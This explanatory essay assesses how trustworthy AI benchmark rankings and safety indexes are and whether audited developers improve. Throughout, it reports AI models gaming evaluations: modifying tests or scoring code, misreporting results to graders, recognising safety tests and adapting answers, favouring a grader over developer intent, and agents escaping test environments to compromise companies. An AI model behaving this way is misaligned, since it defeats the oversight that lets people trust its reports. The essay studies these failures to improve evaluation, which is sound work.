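Many models solved the mathematics problems on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard but did not phrase the answer as the grading program expected, so the program found no answer and gave no credit. It also did not accept 0.333333 as a match for one third. In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the program and rescored all 3,751 submitted models. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that models were credited with 61 more problems on average, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. The scores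 of Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled, those of DeepSeek's models almost tripled, and some models rose by 200 places or more in the overall ranking.

A jump of 200 places on a list of 3,751 is equivalent to about one place in a ranking of 20, and the top four overall stayed the same. The change in DeepSeek's scores is more serious, because readers would have concluded that its models were bad at mathematics when many of the lost points came from the way the models wrote their answers.

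Hugging Face found the fault because Qwen models scored far below the figures their developer had reported. Publishers therefore have good reason to listen when a developer disputes a score, even though the developer has an interest in the result. Users had also reported problems, which is harder for them to do when a publisher keeps its test items private, as Gray Swan does.

Scoring faults can also raise a model's score. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that METR saw models improve their results by modifying the tests or the scoring code, and that Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online.

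A model can do well in a failure ranking by hiding its failures from the grader. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test of cheating in which graders marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's attempts as cheating. At first this looked like a bug in the graders, because the model's account of its work seemed honest, but the numbers in its code differed from the ones it had reported. A grader that relied on the model's account would have passed those attempts. Errors of this kind make a good rank less trustworthy without making a bad rank unfair.

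### Choosing which version to enter

Arena's best-known ranking, Chatbot Arena, turns users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers into a rating. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means that A should win about 64% of the time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that Arena had let a few developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, picking the best of ten versions raised the rating by about 100 points.

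The best score among several equally good versions will usually be better than their true score, because the version that got it was lucky. The average gap is about 1.5 standard errors with ten versions and about 2 with 27. Suppose a developer has ten versions that each cheat 10% of the time, and a publisher tests each in 125 independent runs. The luckiest version will typically cheat in about 6% of its runs. With 27 versions, the luckiest will typically cheat in about 5%.

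Versions usually differ, so part of the gain is real, and customers benefit if the developer releases the version that did best. But Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on Chatbot Arena was the one the public could use.

The researchers also found that developers received very unequal amounts of Arena data. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. This data is useful for training. When the researchers raised its share of a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

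Arena had also silently retired 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirements can distort the ratings of the models that remain, because each rating depends on the opponents a model has faced, and models with few opponents in common are hard to compare.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which develops models and had entered some in Chatbot Arena. They disclose this, and say they became suspicious when one of their models appeared less often than closed ones. Their stake is a reason to check their figures against Arena's reply. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, an article from The AI Research Center, Arena disputed several of the conclusions but accepted some recommendations on labelling provisional results, marking retired models and explaining its methods. The leaderboard now shows the number of contests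 and a confidence interval for each model.

Arena still allows anonymous tests of some unreleased models. Singh and colleagues agreed that there are good reasons for private tests, but wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Labels and confidence intervals don't correct for selection, because the interval around the luckiest of 27 scores looks like any other.

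This is less of a problem for failure rankings, because the publisher can test whatever version is on sale without asking the developer to enter one. Arena's safety ranking of agents covers only open-weight models, which anyone can download and retest. A developer can still buy private evaluations, try several versions against them and release the one that scores best, which might raise its rank by a few places.

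A Chatbot Arena rating is relative, so one developer's tricks lower everyone else's standing, whereas a model's failure rate doesn't depend on the other models in the list. If competitors selected their best versions, Grok could fall in the cheating ranking, but its cheating rate would still be 50.9%.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with because it affects what the model does rather than how the publisher counts it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) describes the company's methods and where each falls short. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect. Inconsistent data or an unrealistic reply from a tool can reveal the test.

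If the best models are also the best at recognising tests, test awareness will inflate the results of top-ranked models more than those of bottom-ranked ones. The most direct evidence comes from peralice, who gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, peralice added a line at the start to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

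| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 did better than the older model with or without the extra line, but the line doubled its lead from 23 points to 46. This was one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Still, the drop for Fable 5.2 is large, and it matters for Gray Swan's ranking because the same model was among the leaders there. Cawley introduced Gray Swan's results by asking whether they marked the end of reward hacking. On a different task, peralice found that Fable 5.2 still exploited flaws in the scoring system.

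Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs on Gray Swan's test. If awareness reduced its cheating there by the same factor of about five, its rate without awareness would be about 20%. That would place it below Claude Opus 5 and level with the worst of the Gemini 4 models, but still at less than half of Grok 4.7's rate. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, so awareness would have had to reduce its cheating more than sixtyfold for its underlying rate to match Grok's. Awareness could therefore easily rearrange the upper half of the list, but it's a poor explanation for the gap between the top and the bottom.

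The factor of five could be too high if Gray Swan's everyday tasks are harder to recognise as tests. It could also be too low, since Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the extra line.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared safety tests with similar situations from real use. In each, an agent working on a long task came across a warning, restriction or other obstacle. All six models handled these situations worse in the tests.

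The two OpenAI researchers then changed what they told the agents. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. For example, an agent might mistake a safety test for a test of persistence and ignore a warning that it would have obeyed in real use.

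A July 2026 paper by Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, helps explain why the objective matters so much. In training, an automatic grader scores a model's output and rewards high scores. A model whose objective is to do what its developer intends behaves the same as one whose objective is the grader's approval, as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends. To tell them apart, the researchers made the grader's approval conflict with the developer's intent.

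凤凰网 reports that the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the company's leadership valued honesty, while the grader rewarded finishing the task even by lying. The other copy's documents said that the leadership valued finishing the task even by lying, while the grader rewarded honesty. The researchers kept this information out of the instructions because the model might have taken it as a sign of a test. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a file that it needed to edit to finish its task.

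A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training broke the promise in 87% of runs after learning that the grader rewarded finishing, and in 9% after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports more broadly that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions as this kind of training goes on. The paper tested o3 and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, all now old, so its results don't show how strong the tendency is in the models at the top of current rankings.

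A model that tries to guess what a test rewards does well on a safety test if it guesses safety, and badly if it guesses finishing the job. Some of the models at the bottom of the cheating ranking may have guessed wrong. Such a model could still be a risk to a customer who uses it as an agent and gives it a performance target, because it might put meeting the target above everything else.

Publishers can't simply remove the runs in which a model mentions a test, because a model may notice a test without saying so. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports results for o3 on a task that tempts a model to falsify records. Between a late stage of training and release, the share of runs in which o3 reasoned about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether o3 had become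 more honest or had only stopped putting such reasoning into words. The same doubt applies to newer models. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found stated awareness of being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

American models no longer have much of an advantage in recognizing when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that this evaluation awareness rose in Chinese models from almost nothing to near the American level within a few months. The lab Neo Research made this finding by testing models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. As awareness spreads, it should distort comparisons between new models less, but it may distort comparisons between new and old models more.

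A better remedy is to make the test indistinguishable from ordinary work. OpenAI replays real conversations with a new model before releasing it. Its paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models judged they were being tested about as often in these replays as in real use, unlike in traditional tests. The replays also forecast misbehaviour better than the previous model's record did for 8 of the 11 types that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release.

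Replays may also catch new kinds of failure that traditional tests miss, because testers usually design those tests around failures they have already seen, as OpenAI points out. But the publisher of a ranking seldom has the private user conversations that a developer can replay. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) explores whether outsiders could use public conversations instead. If they can, that would improve failure rankings more than adding many more invented scenarios.

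### Safety or general ability

Readers might also learn little from a safety ranking that they couldn't learn from a ranking of ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this possibility in *Safetywashing*, whose title refers to presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. They combined each model's results on several ability tests into a single number, then calculated how closely results on each safety test followed that number across dozens of models. Results on many of the safety tests followed it closely.

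If the correlation between a safety test and general ability is 0.8, differences in ability account for 64% of the variation in safety scores (0.8 squared), so the model in last place may simply be the least capable. That wouldn't make the result false, because a model that repeats common myths is a worse source of information, whatever the cause. But its developer could move up the ranking by releasing a more capable model, without doing any work on safety.

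The rankings from 2025 and 2026 mostly don't fit this pattern. Grok 4.6 matched GPT-5.6 Sol on general ability, but FAR.AI had found its predecessor, Grok 4.5, far easier to break than Sol. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was one of the most capable models in ODCV-Bench and broke the rules most often. Small models came first in Arena's ranking of agents and in Vectara's ranking of summaries. These individual cases don't repeat the 2024 calculation, but they are hard to explain if safety scores measure only ability.

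Greater ability can also make a model look less safe. Suppose a weak agent attempts 30% of harmful requests and succeeds at half of those, while a stronger one attempts 20% and succeeds at 90% of those. If the publisher counts only completed harmful requests, the weak agent has a failure rate of 15% and the stronger one 18%, although the weak agent attempts more of them. Arena's ranking of agents may have this weakness. Publishing the attempt rate alongside the success rate would solve the problem.

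Evaluation awareness may bring back the pattern the 2024 paper found. OpenAI reports that during a stage of o3's training aimed only at improving its abilities, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. More capable models could therefore get better safety scores by recognising more of the tests. But in one test that the researchers examined closely, o3 misbehaved about as often at the end of the stage as at the start.

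### Counting real incidents

Felony Bench, a half-joking website, avoids artificial tests by counting real-world acts by AI agents that affected an outside company or person. In its August 2026 count, Anthropic and OpenAI ranked worst, with 8 acts each. Meta had 1, and Google and Moonshot had none. This is almost the reverse of Gray Swan's cheating ranking, in which Anthropic and OpenAI models did best and a Google model came last.

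The list is useful as a record of real events rather than invented scenarios. It includes the break-in at Hugging Face and a case in which an agent using an Anthropic model exploited a faulty booking system to cancel other people's gym classes.

The main problem with Felony Bench as a ranking is that it can include only incidents that have become known. For 11 of the 17 acts, it cites a page that the developer published. If Anthropic and OpenAI had kept quiet and nobody else had revealed those incidents, the site would have had sources for only 5 of Anthropic's acts and 2 of OpenAI's. A developer that never examined its agents' logs would probably score close to zero, so this kind of publicity punishes companies that look for incidents and report them.

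A count also doesn't adjust for how many chances each model had to do harm. Eight incidents in 100 million hours of work is a lower rate than one in 5 million hours, but it looks eight times worse on the list. All but one of the 17 acts took place during tests, mostly of hacking skills. Six of the acts came from tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute was running only Anthropic and OpenAI agents. Google's count of zero might mean that its agents are better behaved, or that fewer people gave them hacking tools and an internet connection.

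The counting rule also has a large effect on scores. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face and internal accounts at four other companies in what Felony Bench treats as one connected incident but counts as five acts. Counting it once would cut OpenAI's total from 8 to 4. The site also leaves out agents that escaped their test environment without affecting anyone else, so it excludes incidents involving Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's ROME agent. Both exclusions are reasonable, but counting such escapes would give Moonshot a score above zero.

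Tests are better than incident counts for comparing developers, because each model faces the same situations and the publisher sees every failure, but incident counts are better for finding dangers that testers hadn't thought of. A fair ranking based on incident counts would require knowing how much each company's agents had worked, and every company would have to search for incidents and report them equally thoroughly.

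### Which differences survive

A gap between two models is worth taking seriously when it is too large for these faults to explain. The table applies that standard to some gaps in the rankings. The verdicts are rough, but most of the gaps are very large or very small.

| Models and test | Results | Is the difference real? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra, cheating | 50.9% and 0.8% | Yes. Neither chance nor a plausible amount of test awareness explains it. |
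| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, cheating | 62.8% and 50.9% | Unclear. Chance could explain it. |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2, cheating | 8.0% and 4.1% | Unclear. Chance or test awareness could explain it. |
| Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, cost of a universal jailbreak | $58 and over $14,000 | Yes. Hundreds of the same expert jailbreaks worked on Grok and none on Sol. |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and Inkling 2 Small, dangerous requests | 8.4% and 3.6% | Probably, but Inkling may have failed at some harmful tasks that it attempted. |
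| Gemini and Copilot, news answers with a significant issue | 76% and 37% | Yes, for sourcing in mid-2025. Their accuracy was similar. |
| Pi and Perplexity, false claims | 57% and 47% | Unclear. Chance could explain it. |

Inkling and Kimi are the only neighbours in the table whose order probably reflects a real difference, and Arena needed 735 requests to tell them apart. Most publishers use far fewer requests, so their rankings usually can't show which of two neighbouring models is worse.

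Repeating a result on another test strengthens it if the two tests are unlikely to share a mistake. A second ranking adds little if it uses the same questions, attacks or judge model as the first. Grok ranked low on three very different tests. A fault like the one at Hugging Face might have distorted one of those results, but separate faults are unlikely to have lowered its rank on all three.

Repeating tests helps less with evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others, so good results on five tests could all be inflated for the same reason. Bad results are less doubtful, since a model that cheats even when it may suspect a test is unlikely to behave better outside tests. If a model does badly because it misunderstood a test's purpose, as Hsu and Arnesen found, a second test with a different design should reveal the mistake. A repeated low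 rank is therefore more informative than a repeated high one.

Even a well-supported low rank applies only to the versions that the publisher tested, and a developer's newer models may do better. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came last on ODCV-Bench, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash came last on Gray Swan's cheating test. But every Gemini 4 model in Gray Swan's ranking cheated less than a third as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash.

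## Whether developers improve after a low rank

Google released its Gemini 4 models before Gray Swan's cheating ranking came out, so it can't have improved them in response. Developers replace their models every few months, and a new one is often better whether or not anyone ranked the old one. To show that a ranking caused an improvement, a researcher needs measurements from before and after publication, and preferably some similar companies that the ranking left out. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), a study of software that analyses faces, came closest to this.

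### The companies that Gender Shades named

Their study followed up Gender Shades, an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of programs that guess whether the person in a photograph is male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii sold these programs to other businesses to build into their products. In May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested the programs on photographs of members of parliament, of whom about 45% were women and 46% had darker skin. In some widely used sets of photographs, fewer than a quarter of the people were women or only about 5% had darker skin, so a program could score well on them while doing badly on darker-skinned women.

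All three programs failed badly on them. Microsoft's was wrong about 21% of the time and the other two more than a third of the time, compared with about half the time for random guessing.

In December 2017, the researchers privately sent the three companies their paper with the company names removed. They published the results with the names in February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added programs from Amazon and Kairos.

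By then, all three named companies had released new versions, all within about seven months. Their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's error rate on the same group was 31.37% and Kairos's was 22.50%. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each program's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
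|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

The companies did not narrow the gap by making the programs worse for everyone else. Total errors fell too, by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

The main weakness of the study is that nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved just as much from a worse start. This is hard to believe for Amazon. To match IBM's improvement, the smallest of the three, Amazon would have had to start at an error rate of about 49%, hardly better than random guessing, and to match Megvii's, at about 62%. Kairos could have matched IBM's improvement from a start of about 40%, which is bad but possible.

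The sample of five companies is also very small. If naming made no difference and the five ranked in random order, the three named companies would still take the top three places one time in ten. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't choose the other two at random. They picked Amazon after news that it was promoting its software to the police, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first audit.

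Kairos's founder had read the first audit and written publicly about the problem, yet the company's program still did worse on darker-skinned women than any of the three named companies' new versions. Knowing about the fault was apparently not enough to get it fixed, though Kairos was also much smaller than IBM or Microsoft and may have had less money to spend on it.

Public statements were a poor guide to who had fixed the problem. Megvii said the least in English about the audit but improved the most. IBM announced that its new program had an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the faces on which its program was at least 99% confident, which left out many of the hard ones. A developer's claim to have fixed a fault therefore needs an independent retest.

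The dates suggest that a private warning prompted at least one repair, which is relevant to the dispute over private reporting. IBM released its new version 66 days after the private notice and only two weeks after the results became public, so it had presumably started work before anyone publicly named it. Microsoft took 189 days and Megvii 190. All three companies could expect publication to follow, however, so the study can't show whether they would have acted on a warning that was going to stay private.

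### Repairs that stop at the audited task

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) provides part of the missing comparison. It tested programs from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities, after the follow-up study had publicly named Amazon and Amazon had released a new version. When guessing sex, Amazon's program had a gap of 0.5 points between the groups it handled best and worst, compared with 31.4 points on the parliamentary photographs 14 months earlier. Microsoft's gap was 0.25 points. Clarifai, which no public audit had covered before, had a gap of 19.1 points.

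The celebrity photographs may have been easier than the parliamentary ones, which would exaggerate Amazon's progress. But Clarifai's program was tested on the same photographs and still did far worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Amazon's large gap almost disappeared after an audit named the company, while Clarifai, the one company that auditors had never named, still had a large gap. That makes it considerably more likely that the audits caused the repairs.

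The researchers also tested how well the programs estimated people's ages, which the earlier audits had not covered. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within eight years. Microsoft and Amazon had nearly closed their gaps in identifying sex, but each had a gap of about 29 points on age, compared with about 11 for Clarifai. The researchers suggest that public audits may give companies a reason to fix only the tasks that auditors test.

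Nobody had measured the age gaps before, so they might have been even larger in 2017. Guessing someone's age is also harder than guessing their sex. Still, whatever the two companies did to guess darker-skinned women's sex more accurately, they had clearly not done enough to improve guesses of their age.

Very good results on the audited task and poor results on a related one are disappointing for users, but they suggest that Microsoft and Amazon were responding to the audit. If the companies had been improving their face analysis in general, one would expect the age gaps to have shrunk too.

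The audit was also limited to guessing someone's sex from a photograph. Wrongly matching a face to a suspect matters more, and it was what worried people most. In 2019, NIST tested 189 face recognition programs on matching and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the program. A police department that bought face recognition because the vendor had closed its gap on Gender Shades would have been relying on a test that didn't measure matching.

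One fix may also have caused harm. After the audit, IBM assembled a more varied collection of faces from photographs on Flickr. The owners had allowed others to reuse the photographs, but neither they nor the people pictured had agreed to their use in a face recognition dataset. A ranking based only on error rates would reflect the program's improvement but not the loss of privacy.

In June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon said it would stop police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a federal law. These steps went much further than a software update, and they came during mass protests for racial equality in the United States, more than two years after the first audit. The audits had given campaigners evidence to quote, but the timing suggests that the protests forced the decisions.

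Retests for AI model rankings should also cover related faults. If a developer ranks low for cheating, for example, the publisher could check whether the developer's next model still misreports its results.

### Changes in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the best-known repeated ranking of AI developers themselves. It grades companies twice a year, and the July 2026 edition was the fourth. Its 37 indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (a company's written rules for dangerous models), existential safety (its plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds people), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

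The institute's staff collect the evidence, and the seven reviewers grade the domains that fit their expertise. Each reviewer decides how much each indicator counts. The institute converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores. The scorecard rounds that score down to a letter grade, so a company needs at least 2.3 for a C+, 1.0 for a D or 0.7 for a D-.

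The summer scorecard gives the companies' winter letter grades but not their winter scores. If the institute used the same grade boundaries both times, the letter grades still show how small each change could have been.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Smallest change that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | None |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | Down 0.02 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | None |
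| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | Up 0.02 |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | Down 0.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | None |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | Down 0.35 |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | Down 0.53 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | Not known |

OpenAI's fall from C+ to C might mean almost nothing. Its score is so close to the boundary that the institute's report gives the company a C on the scorecard and a C+ in the text.

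xAI also came close to a higher grade, missing a D- by 0.05. If four reviewers graded each domain, and two of them had given xAI a D- instead of an F in a single domain, its overall score would have risen by about 0.06, enough for a D-. But xAI had a D in the winter, so its score fell by at least 0.35 in total, which is too much to explain by how close it was to the grade boundary.

The institute also changed the test slightly. It kept 35 indicators and added two, on serious incidents and military use, to the domain on current harms. The serious incidents indicator probably hurt xAI, because reviewers criticised the company over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including children. But each domain is only a sixth of the overall score. For this domain alone to explain xAI's fall, the company's score there would have had to drop by at least 2.1 points, from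 a C or better, which would be a surprisingly good winter grade for a company with a D overall. DeepSeek would have needed a winter grade of nearly an A in the same domain. The panel also gained a new member, so some of the change could come from a different mix of judges.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the index, but it would have done so even if its own score had not changed. Its D in the winter means that it already had at least 1.0, and xAI and Z.ai, the two companies between it and the top three, both fell below that. Meta's score did improve, by between 0.02 and 0.32. The reviewers credited it with a more detailed safety framework and more testing, and its payments to outsiders who find faults now cover catastrophic risks.

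Meta's improvement has at least two other possible explanations. The institute notes that Meta and four other companies published or updated their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. It also reports that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI shifted after a change of leadership. A new head of AI with different views could have made the same changes even if nobody had graded the company.

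Of the four companies that got a D in the index's winter edition, Meta rose in the next edition, while Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. This would be surprising if a bad grade strongly pushed companies to improve, but four companies over about seven months are limited evidence. All four might also have done worse without the index.

A good rank has not held companies to their promises either. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development unilaterally if their models come close to agreed danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The reviewers criticised Anthropic's retreat in particular, but the company still came first and kept its C+. They also found that safety frameworks rarely state their limits in numbers, a complaint made in earlier editions too.

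The index detects changes in companies' documents better than changes in their conduct. It relies mostly on what companies publish about themselves, and the institute says it has to assume these documents are truthful. A company can therefore raise its grade by writing a better policy before it changes anything else. Such a policy still has some value because it gives outsiders a promise to hold the company to.

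### Changes in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, another company report card, covers a longer period and has a more precise scoring method, but it grades only openness. Researchers at Stanford and other universities launched it in October 2023. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that others can build products on. The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about what a developer discloses, such as the wages of the people who prepare its training data, and the developer gets a point for each yes.

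| Edition | Developers scored | Mean score | Top score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers' own searches |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the developers |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven developers, searches for six |

The rise of 21 points in seven months looks like a success for the index. The rise also went against the trend described at the index's launch, when Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) cited the project's lead, Rishi Bommasani, as saying that companies were becoming less transparent. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, kept the same 100 questions and the same standard for a yes. All eight developers they scored a second time improved, by 19 points on average.

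But the researchers had switched from searching for published information in 2023 to asking the developers for information in 2024. Some of the extra points must come from facts that were already public but that the first search missed. Most don't, since the average developer disclosed something new on 16.6 of the questions.

These new disclosures are some of the best evidence that a company report card can change what developers do. The developers released the information in reports they wrote for the index, so it's hard to think of another immediate cause. Bommasani and colleagues are rightly more cautious about the rest of the increase. Companies seldom explain why they change their practices, and they usually have several reasons.

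However, the 2024 disclosures don't show that developers were responding to a low rank. About half the points scored by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer came from newly disclosed information. Only AI21 Labs had been scored in the 2023 index, so the other two can't have been reacting to a bad result of their own. Being asked detailed questions, and knowing that the answers would affect a public score, seems to have been enough to make them disclose new information.

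The developers at the bottom in 2023 responded in different ways. Amazon, which had the lowest score at 12, rose to 41 in 2024 and scored 39 in 2025. AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 75, then fell to 66. Inflection, also in the bottom group, declined to take part in 2024 and no longer appeared in the index.

Amazon and AI21 Labs had the most room to improve and the easiest questions still to answer, so their gains don't prove that a low rank shamed them into opening up. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave Amazon no points for its disclosures about training data, labour, computing power, training methods or risks. A company in that position can gain many points by disclosing facts it has no particular reason to hide. OpenAI, which had started near the top, gained only one point in 2024.

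The 2025 edition is harder to interpret. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) takes its title from the fall in the average score, but the questions had also changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only 9 of the 100 questions the same, altered 36 and added 55 new ones. Many became stricter. For example, developers could get a point in earlier editions for saying in general terms what their model could do, but in 2025 they had to list the abilities they had specifically trained it to have.

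The list of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were added, and Midjourney and xAI tied for the lowest score, 14. The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but the average for the six companies in all three editions fell by only about 11. Some of the 17-point decline therefore comes from adding companies that disclose less. An unknown part of the remaining 11 points comes from the harder questions.

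All six companies faced the new questions, so the differences between them are more informative than the average. Amazon's score fell by 2 points, Anthropic's by 5, Google's by 6, AI21 Labs' by 9, OpenAI's by 14 and Meta's by 29. Harder questions alone don't easily explain why Meta's score halved while Amazon's barely moved. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta fell from first to last among the six, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

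Some companies have also stopped disclosing information they once published. In 2024, AI21 Labs published figures for the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model. In 2025 it did not, even though it had one of the highest scores in the index. A score records what a company discloses about its current model, so an improvement lasts only if the company discloses the same information with each release.

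The most worrying change is that fewer developers take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 developers the researchers approached sent a report, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. One company that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another that its staff were too busy, and a third that such transparency wasn't suitable for a company that sells mainly to businesses. The last excuse is particularly weak, because the three highest-scoring companies (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses.

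A company can avoid being scored by refusing to take part. Wan and colleagues scored six absent companies anyway because those companies were too important to leave out, but ten others have no score, including Microsoft, which had scored close to the average in 2024. Scoring absent companies takes more work, but it removes much of the benefit of refusing.

The scores are also an inexact measure of openness. Companies could dispute their draft scores in 2025, which raised the average by almost 10 points. A company that ignores the researchers may therefore score low partly because nobody told them what they had missed. This is unlikely to explain all of xAI's 27-point gap from the average, and a low score is reasonable for a company that won't answer questions about its openness.

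Even among companies that take part, the index seems to increase disclosure much more on some subjects than on others. Training data was among the subjects developers disclosed least in all three editions. Copyright lawsuits give them a good reason not to reveal where they got their data, and a few points in an index are a small reward for disclosures that could help the plaintiffs. Disclosure is still possible for a company that wants it, since IBM earned every available point on data and computing power.

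The index has had more success where companies lose little by disclosing. An earlier review of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their models from theft found that 11 had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their measures, and Wan and colleagues report that some did so because of the index. The lists of companies differ, so the two shares are not directly comparable.

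Five of the largest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, clustered in the middle of the 2025 list. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. If so, a ranking can lead a big company to improve from a very low score but has little effect after that. Amazon's rise from 12 to around 40 fits this explanation well, although one company's record doesn't prove a general rule.

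### How xAI, Google and Meta have responded

xAI's clearest response has been to refuse to take part. The transparency researchers approached it for the 2024 and 2025 editions, and it sent no report either time. It had answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for every earlier edition of the safety index, but it did not do so in 2026. MLCommons' list of missing models also includes a preview version of Grok 3.

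When xAI stopped filling in the institute's survey, it lost points and fell in the ranking, but it also became less accountable, which matters more. The survey's 35 questions cover subjects that companies seldom write about publicly, such as how employees can report dangers and what outside testers may see, and the institute publishes the answers. Filling it in is one of the few times a developer explains its conduct to someone who will then judge it.

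xAI has not ignored safety paperwork altogether. It updated its safety framework before the summer index, and it has published some of the standing instructions that it gives Grok. The reviewers found the framework useful in parts but pointed out that it doesn't say who decides what happens when a model crosses a danger limit. Grok's low ranks during 2026 don't show an obvious recovery either, though they came from different tests and so can't show whether any one fault got better or worse.

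Google cooperates much more. It sent reports for both later editions of the transparency index and answered the safety survey. It also extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, models that act against their developers' intentions, and internal use of models. But its grade stayed at C, and the reviewers saw a gap between the public statements of Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, and the company's unhelpful approach to legislation.

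Gemini's test results show little about how Google reacts to a ranking. Gemini's sourcing barely changed between the BBC's two tests, but the second began only a few months after the BBC published the results of the first. The Gemini 4 models cheat less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Gray Swan tested them all for the same list.

Meta's transparency score halved in 2025 even though the company sent the researchers a report, but its safety grade rose in 2026 after it published a fuller framework. One possible explanation is that the safety index came later, after Meta had changed its leadership. Another is that the indexes measure different things, since a company can write detailed rules for dangerous models and still disclose very little about how it built its models.

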